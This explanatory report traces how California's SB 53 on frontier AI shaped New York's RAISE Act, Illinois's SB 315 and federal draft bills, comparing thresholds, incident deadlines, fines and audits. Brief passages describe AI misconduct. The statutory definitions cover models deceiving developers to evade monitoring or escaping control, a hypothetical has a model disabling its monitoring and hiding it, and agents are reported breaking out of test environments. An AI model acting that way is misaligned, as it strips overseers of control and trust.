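# How California's SB 53 influenced frontier AI law in New York, other states, Congress and the European Union

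## What does SB 53 require, and why could other governments copy it?

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws much like it, members of Congress have drafted similar bills, and the European Union had already published a code of practice covering many of the same subjects. It is unclear how much of the similarity comes from California, because SB 53 itself drew on an earlier bill, an expert report and AI companies' existing practices.

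### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced a tougher bill, SB 1047, the year before. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

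In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and size. He argued that a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the big ones could give the public false confidence. He also wanted any rules to rest on evidence about how AI was actually developing. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that nobody could hold the AI companies to their safety promises, which "rarely work out well for the public." He added that he would work with the experts the governor was assembling.

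Newsom had asked three people to lead that group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no bill. The group reasoned that evidence that AI might assist biological attacks or hacking, or escape human control, was growing but inconclusive, and that a government that waited for proof might wait too long. It therefore favored rules that produce evidence, an approach it called "trust but verify." Developers would disclose their safety practices, and whistleblowers and outside evaluators who scrutinized them would have some protection. Government would collect reports of things going wrong, beginning with a narrow list of harms so that useful reports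 were not lost among irrelevant ones.

Wiener had already introduced SB 53 by then, in February 2025, but that version was largely a whistleblower measure for workers at AI labs, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments he announced on 9 July would turn the working group's recommendations into law.

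Lawmakers amended the bill again in early September, after talks with the Newsom administration. Wiener described the changes at a hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The attorney general would no longer have the power to issue regulations, and the Department of Technology would instead send the legislature recommended changes each year. Companies would give the state their assessments of models in internal use confidentially, whereas the previous draft had made them public. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that lawmakers also removed an earlier version's requirement for third-party audits. (Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report.) The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according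 to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

### Who the law covers

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer (the full enacted text is on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

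Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model all count towards the 10^26-operation threshold. If a company spends 0.9 × 10^26 operations on the original training run and another 0.2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, it has a frontier model. A firm that uses little computing power to adapt somebody else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the firm itself has used or intends to use.

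This threshold is still based on size, which Newsom had criticized in SB 1047. The legislature partly conceded his point in its findings, acknowledging that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

| Matter | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
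| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send summaries to the state, by default every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | The same, and an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

### The two key definitions

Most of these duties depend on the meaning of "catastrophic risk." Under the statute it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

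- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out anything the federal government lawfully does, as well as information that the public could get in much the same form without using a foundation model. It also leaves out harm that a model and other software caused together, if the model's own part in it was not material. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

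A "critical safety incident" is any one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

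The threshold for reporting is high. Thieves could copy a frontier model's weights and the developer would not have to tell the state unless somebody was harmed. Only the deception category can apply before any damage is done. Singer and Phillips-Robins thought the narrow list of reportable incidents would save companies work but might leave governments less able to deal with future harms. The list follows the working group's advice to begin narrowly. The group also wanted the list reviewed regularly, but SB 53's yearly review covers only the definitions of who and what falls under the law.

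### What developers must do

The frontier AI framework is a public document in which a large frontier developer explains its approach to ten matters, including the capability thresholds it uses to recognize a dangerous model, the mitigations it applies, its security for unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors, and its handling of models that only its own staff use. The act sets no thresholds or safety standards of its own. A company could comply by writing a fairly weak framework, but breaking that framework is a violation. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not require companies to hire outside assessors, only to explain their approach to using them. A separate, later California law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess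 Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

Developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies can include all of this in the "system card" or "model card" they already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they cut and keep the full text for five years.

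Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also file reports. The office also receives developers' confidential summaries of risks from internal use. From 2027, it must give the governor and legislature an anonymized annual summary of the incident reports.

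The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The definitions in these provisions refer to foundation models generally, so they also cover a frontier developer's smaller models. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

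Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which rise with the severity of the violation to a maximum of $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies that, according to Wiener, spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

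### Why the text is easy to adopt

The law covers a handful of companies, and a similar law in any other state would cover mostly the same ones. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that, in October 2025, outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. As Wiener told the committee, the duties apply to companies that do business in California, wherever they are headquartered. Another state that adopted the same definitions would therefore cover few new companies, and those already covered in California could submit documents they had already written. That state would also copy the law's gaps. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

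Most of what the bill required was also familiar to the companies. The legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice," but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. "They've all made those commitments," Wiener said at the hearing, and the bill required the companies to be open about them. This kept opposition from the developers low. Anthropic endorsed the bill, The Hill reported, and Meta called the law "a positive step" in a statement published by the Times of San Diego (2025).

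The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the 2 September draft includes an objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, that "catastrophic risk" was vague and that companies would spend their time documenting speculative dangers. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Lima-Strong that regulating how the technology is developed risked squeezing out startups. His concern has little force against the final text, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the framework requirement and the penalties. The complaint about paperwork is fairer, although much of that paperwork already existed.

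Governments can also copy SB 53 without creating a new regulator. Developers don't need a license to train or release a model, and the proposed Board of Frontier Models was dropped. An emergency office receives incident reports, and the attorney general enforces the law in court. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted that California's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, which was later assigned to the emergency office.

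SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard can satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by meeting that standard, even if it never sends a report to the state. If it falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law. The framework and transparency report requirements still apply, but state legislators can cite the provision when critics say that state AI laws will pile up on top of federal ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that, if California implemented it correctly, the law would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government."

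Newsom wanted other governments to copy SB 53. His office called the law "a model for the nation to follow" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and he wrote that California had a chance to "provide a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" (Newsom, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, 2025). If federal standards came to "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill," he wrote, California should align its rules with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting demands, while keeping the "high bar" of SB 53.

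### Telling influence from resemblance

Matching text, lawmakers' stated intent, and timing are better evidence of what legislators elsewhere did than a governor's hopes. The working group's influence on SB 53 is a good test case because all three kinds of evidence are present.

Matching text is the most direct evidence of influence. One of the legislature's findings, about building "a robust and transparent evidence environment," repeats a principle from Bommasani and colleagues word for word. Another repeats their sentence on the key instruments of transparency but omits "third-party evaluations," much as the bill had dropped its audits. Newsom's "blueprint" line also nearly matches their wording. But two texts can match because both drew on an earlier one. The figure of 10^26 operations was in SB 1047, according to Wiener, and before that in President Biden's since-rescinded executive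 order on AI, so a later bill with the same number need not have taken it from SB 53. A long run of identical definitions is much harder to explain that way.

Stated intent means lawmakers naming their source, as the California legislature did when it cited the working group's report in its findings. Such statements call for some caution, because politicians may want to say they followed a respected model or to play down a compromise.

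Timing is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence on its own, but it can rule influence out. SB 53 was mostly a whistleblower bill in February 2025, the report by Bommasani and colleagues appeared in June, and the transparency duties were added in July. The dates give less support to the claim that California influenced other states. By June, three months before SB 53 took its final form, legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills to make AI companies publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits.

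## How did New York's RAISE Act come to resemble SB 53?

The RAISE Act resembles SB 53 because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on it. The legislature passed its own, stricter bill in June 2025, when SB 53 was still mostly a whistleblower measure. Hochul signed that bill in December on the understanding that lawmakers would replace it with one built on California's text. They did, and she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026.

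### The bill that lawmakers passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on 27 March. Both houses passed it on 12 June (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). SB 53 gained its transparency duties a month later, so the legislature cannot have copied them.

As passed by the New York State Legislature, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "large developers," companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and put safeguards in place against "critical harm." Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion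 in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Large developers also had to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.

The strictest clause barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban. New York's ban covered more than public releases because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, except to train or evaluate models or to comply with the law.

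Lawmakers had already softened the bill a little. The New York State Legislature's March version counted any model "distilled" from a frontier model (a smaller model trained with the help of the larger one) as a frontier model too. The June text counted it only if the computing cost more than $5 million. The passed text also left out the yearly audits that lawmakers had considered, although *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists an annual audit among the act's duties.

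### Lobbying and the governor's rewrite

Hochul took her time with the RAISE Act, which reached her only in December. Once a New York governor asks for a bill, she has 10 days to act on it during the legislative session and 30 days outside it, Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A bill she has not signed by the end of the year dies.

During this interval, Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC, a trade association, held fundraisers for Hochul, The American Prospect reported. A Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law. Supporters of the bill also held a fundraiser for her, so the donations do not establish why she acted as she did. Meanwhile, a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against Bores,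 who was running for Congress. According to Andrews, it called his bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws."

On 9 December, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Hochul sent the legislature her proposed changes to the RAISE Act. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* first reported that she proposed to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's, with minimal alterations, citing two unnamed people who had seen the document. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gave the same account, also from unnamed sources. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), whose reporters saw the proposal themselves, said that it closely mirrored the California law.

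That left ten days for negotiation. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the two sides were deadlocked at first because Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer and legislators could not accept weakening the bill so much. In the end she kept California's text as the base, and legislators won some additions. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Their safety frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, whereas California asks how they "approach" it. A new state office would oversee the law. Fines would rise to $3 million for repeat violations, although Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. Legislators gave up the ban on deploying dangerous models and the test based on computing costs.

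### Signing one text and enacting another

A New York governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it. By December 2025 the legislature was out of session until January, and the June bill would have expired at the end of the year. The usual solution is a chapter amendment, which MultiState describes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor negotiates changes with the sponsor and the legislature's leaders, signs the original bill, and relies on lawmakers to pass the changes as a second bill in the new year. The sponsors avoid a veto but have to vote to reverse part of the bill they passed.

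Hochul signed the June text on 19 December. In her approval memorandum (number 76, according to BillTrack50, 2025), she wrote that she was signing on the basis of an agreement with the legislature to make "certain clarifications." She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection fairly describes some of what she removed. A company could reasonably ask what counts as an "unreasonable risk," and California's law at least lists ten matters that a framework must cover. But vagueness does not explain why she wanted to cut the fines by 90 percent.

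Lawmakers introduced the second bill (A9449 in the Assembly, S8828 in the Senate) in January 2026. It repealed and replaced the whole June article and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and the New York State Legislature's *New York § 1424* (2026) carries the date 19 March 2026. Hochul did not sign the amendment until 27 March, so the stricter original was nominally in force for eight days.

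### The three texts compared

| Matter | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Other frontier developers | No duties | Basic transparency reports; incident reports | As in SB 53 |
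| Size of harm | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | As in SB 53 |
| What large developers publish | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework and transparency reports | As in SB 53, with the framework "in detail" |
| Limit on releasing dangerous models | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
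| Whistleblower protections | None | Yes | None |
| Registration and fees | None | None | Both, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration and fees |
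| General power to write rules | None | None | The new office |

Most of the text in the last column comes from SB 53. The amendment printed by the New York State Legislature reproduces SB 53's definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident," including the exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government. It also copies from the findings, where the legislature gives its reasons for the law. The last finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is that lawmakers intend to create more transparency, "but" that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. New York's last finding is the same sentence with "but" changed to "and."

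The RAISE Act even seems to contain a cross-reference left over from copying SB 53. Both laws exempt large developers' summaries of internal-use risks from public records disclosure. California's exemption refers to the section on transparency, which contains the duty to send those summaries. New York's exemption also refers to its act's section on transparency, although the drafters put the duty in the section on reporting.

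The evidence that SB 53 influenced the RAISE Act is that the two laws contain identical wording, California adopted that wording first, and Governor Hochul said that New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework," in a statement that Andrews quotes.

Switching from a computing-cost test to a revenue test changes which companies have the main duties. A startup that has spent $150 million training frontier models and earns $40 million a year would have had every duty in the act under the June bill. Under the amended act, it must publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but it faces no fine if it fails to. Route Fifty noted that the June test would also have covered more foreign developers, including Chinese ones, which tend to have lower revenues. Conversely, the amended act would cover a company with $600 million in revenue that trained a model above 10^26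 operations for only $60 million, while the June bill would not have.

New York's largest addition is the office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The office can write the rules it needs to implement the act, and it may consider requiring more reports, for example on what happened after an incident. It can therefore tighten the law without new legislation, at least on reporting and publication.

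Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. The statement names the company's contacts and major owners, meaning anyone with a stake of at least 5 percent in a privately held company or at least 50 percent in a publicly traded one. A developer that has not filed may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a license, except that the act gives the office no power to turn down a developer because its model is dangerous.

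New York also closed a small gap in the provision on federal standards by requiring developers that follow an approved federal standard for incident reporting to send the state copies of their federal reports. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) pointed out that no such standard existed yet.

### One incident, two deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer find logs suggesting that one of its frontier models has switched off part of its monitoring and hidden the fact. Nobody was testing the model for such behavior, and its actions suggest a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The logs are enough to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and the engineers confirm it on 8 March.

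New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. California gives them 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Suppose logs give a developer reason to believe at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March that an incident has occurred, and its engineers confirm it on 8 March. On the natural reading of New York's rule, the earlier moment counts, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. California's deadline is 16 March if the logs count as discovery, or 23 March if only confirmation counts, which is how Route Fifty understood the rule. New York would therefore receive the report 12 to 19 days sooner. For incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York copied California's 24-hour rule.

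Once the company has written a report for New York, it has little reason to wait another two weeks to send California the same facts. It could easily end up following New York's deadline in both states.

But the faster deadline applies to fewer events than New York's legislators first intended. Suppose thieves copy a company's model weights and nobody gets hurt. Under the June bill, the company would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act adopts California's narrower definition of a reportable event, under which the company would probably not have to report the theft to either state.

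### Watered down, or a unified benchmark?

Route Fifty's headline called the result "watered down," which is accurate in that the amended act forbids less and carries lighter penalties than the June bill. It drops the ban on dangerous deployments and the duties to put safeguards in place and keep repeatable test records. The June bill also let the attorney general seek a court order to stop a violation, while the amended act's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties.

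The amendment strengthened parts of the law. It halved the number of casualties needed for an event to count as a catastrophe, gave smaller frontier developers some duties, and required large ones to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also added a dedicated regulator, which the June bill lacked. But it removed the ban on deploying dangerous models, which matters more than the quarterly summaries, and I expect most supporters of the June bill would still prefer it.

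Hochul's phrase "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" fits the published documents well. The law firm Morrison Foerster found in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can write each once, provided the framework includes the detail New York requires. Andrews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed having similar laws in two large states. However, the two states set different deadlines and fines, and only New York requires developers to register and pay fees.

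The sponsors claimed a victory over the industry. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a release on the New York State Senate's website, described the act as a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms," and Gounardes told reporters that it was the strongest law in the country. He had a good case on deadlines, fines and oversight compared with SB 53, the only similar state law at the time, though New York's act lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. The claim to have beaten the industry is weaker. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and praised her for largely aligning the act with California's law, as it had asked.

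Bores claimed more modestly that the negotiations had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety." New York's additions support his claim. But SB 53 also weakened New York's law, because it gave Hochul and the bill's opponents a finished alternative that a Democratic governor had already signed. Nobody can know what Hochul would have done without SB 53; she might have signed something closer to the June bill, or vetoed it.

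### Putting the act into effect

The amended article, published in the state's official code as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). As deputy director, he will oversee the act's rollout.

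DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September her office had publicized an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous or possibly illegal AI development, but the RAISE Act itself does not protect whistleblowers from dismissal.

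The public will see little of what companies report. Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, as they are from California's under SB 53. DIGIT must publish the names of registered developers, and from 2028 it will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents. It can share individual incident reports with other government bodies, including the attorney general.

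Hochul has since shown interest in going further than the text she imposed. At the September news conference, held after several cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies, she said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch." On 10 November she announced a state center for independent testing of frontier AI (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent audits and might limit the computing power that AI companies use (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Newsom has also proposed a kill switch, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one.

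## How have other states and Congress used SB 53?

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act takes most of its design from the California and New York laws but adds a yearly third-party audit, which neither state requires. Members of Congress have also borrowed from SB 53, although their first bills would have displaced the state laws they drew on.

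### What Illinois took

The evidence that Illinois borrowed from SB 53 is nearly as good as the evidence for New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Legislators acknowledged the borrowing in Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), which calls the act "modeled after similar laws in California and New York." The timing is also consistent with borrowing, since the bill had cleared the legislature by 29 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), two months after Hochul signed New York's rewrite.

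The Illinois measure contains all the familiar parts of SB 53. Its definition of a frontier model matches California's, including the rule that later modifications count towards the computing total, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's emergency management agency. In California, these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services.

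Illinois drew on both California's and New York's laws where the two differ. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as in New York, and must tell both the attorney general and the emergency agency. Like SB 53 but unlike the RAISE Act, the Illinois act has whistleblower provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine lists among the Illinois additions stronger duties on companies' internal whistleblower channels and a clause that stops local governments from regulating AI. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

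### How the audits work

Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework and is the main source of information about whether it has followed that framework. The attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework, but has to find out about the violation first. Suppose a developer's framework says that staff will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and a team in a hurry skips the test. California might learn of this from a whistleblower, after something went wrong, or not at all.

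Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act also has rules on the auditor's access, how the results are reported, how long they are kept and what must be published. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, after companies have spent a year under the rest of the act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

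Outside audits are a good but partial answer to the complaint that developers check themselves. The developer hires the auditor, so, as in financial auditing, a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An audit of compliance is also only as demanding as the developer's framework. An auditor could catch the skipped biological-weapons test if the framework had promised one, but otherwise might find no violation.

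The idea of yearly audits did not come from SB 53 as enacted. Illinois legislators were already considering them in June 2025, and in effect they restored a requirement that California had removed from its own bill. Other states may benefit without requiring their own audits, because the same few companies will publish much the same framework in all three states. If an Illinois auditor finds that a company has ignored its framework and the finding becomes public, California's attorney general can read it too.

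### Other states, and California again

On frontier AI, Connecticut's SB 5 only sets whistleblower rules for frontier developers. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed frontier AI bills, but neither state had enacted one when Illinois became the third state to do so. Michigan's HB 4668 is weak evidence of California's influence. Its sponsor introduced it in June 2025, before legislators added transparency duties to SB 53, so the bill's original text cannot have come from those duties.

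California returned to outside checking in September 2026 with SB 813, its law on independent assessments, and AB 1405, which concerns the auditors themselves.

### The first federal drafts

In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It could have stopped most of this state legislation before it began, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration still needed the courts or Congress to overturn a state law, because an executive order could not do so.

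Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. It acts as a ceiling if it displaces state law entirely, and as a floor if it displaces only weaker state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which leaned towards a ceiling (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives the sponsors' account). The Illinois bill had cleared the legislature six days earlier, and IAPP's *A view from DC* says the timing was probably not a coincidence. OpenAI had published its own federal plan two days before the draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes that plan as a proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the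 states.

The draft uses SB 53's vocabulary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists "catastrophic risk," "critical safety incident," "frontier AI framework," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" among the defined terms. Shared terms are weaker evidence of borrowing than identical definitions, but this many are unlikely to be a coincidence. The draft also kept SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and its 15-day deadline for reporting an incident.

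The sponsors changed a good deal around that core:

- **Who is covered.** Developers with less than $50 million in revenue would have had no duties, whereas SB 53 makes even the smallest frontier developer report incidents. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complained that this could let off a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which had raised over $3 billion and had nothing to sell.
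- **Fines.** The maximum was $1 million per violation per day, against California's $1 million per violation. The same essay worked out that a company earning $30 billion a year could defy the law on one count for a full year and pay $365 million, or about 1 percent of its revenue.
- **Audits.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license "independent verification organizations," which large developers would have to hire. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, they would check each company twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked, report to the director, and be able to refer violations to the Attorney General.

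The federal auditors would also have judged whether a company's framework and mitigations were adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, which goes further than checking whether the company keeps its promises. A company with a weak framework would have found it harder to pass the audit.

In exchange, the states would have lost some of their power for three years. Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ-Roll Call, wrote that the preemption covered laws on developing models but not on using or deploying them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) said the draft would not preempt state frontier laws, while DLA Piper thought it could preempt all three. DLA Piper's reading is more plausible because the framework requirement in these laws is mostly about how a company builds and tests its models. But development and deployment would have been hard to separate.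 A transparency report is due when a company releases a model, so a state could argue that the reporting requirement regulates deployment.

Safety groups liked much of the draft but not its preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, as saying the bill takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling."

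### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The bill moved closer to what New York and Illinois had added to SB 53. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong essay, noted that the deadline for reporting incidents had dropped from 15 days to 72 hours. The bill would also create a public register of larger developers that names their owners, which resembles New York's registration rule. The sponsors may have taken these ideas from the states, but they may also have had their own reasons, and 72 hours is a common deadline for reporting cyber incidents.

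The same essay welcomed a test based on spending. Such a test would apply the heavier duties to companies with little revenue but very large development budgets, much as New York's June 2025 bill would have done.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power with no counterpart in SB 53. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could request a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and a developer that defied the order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

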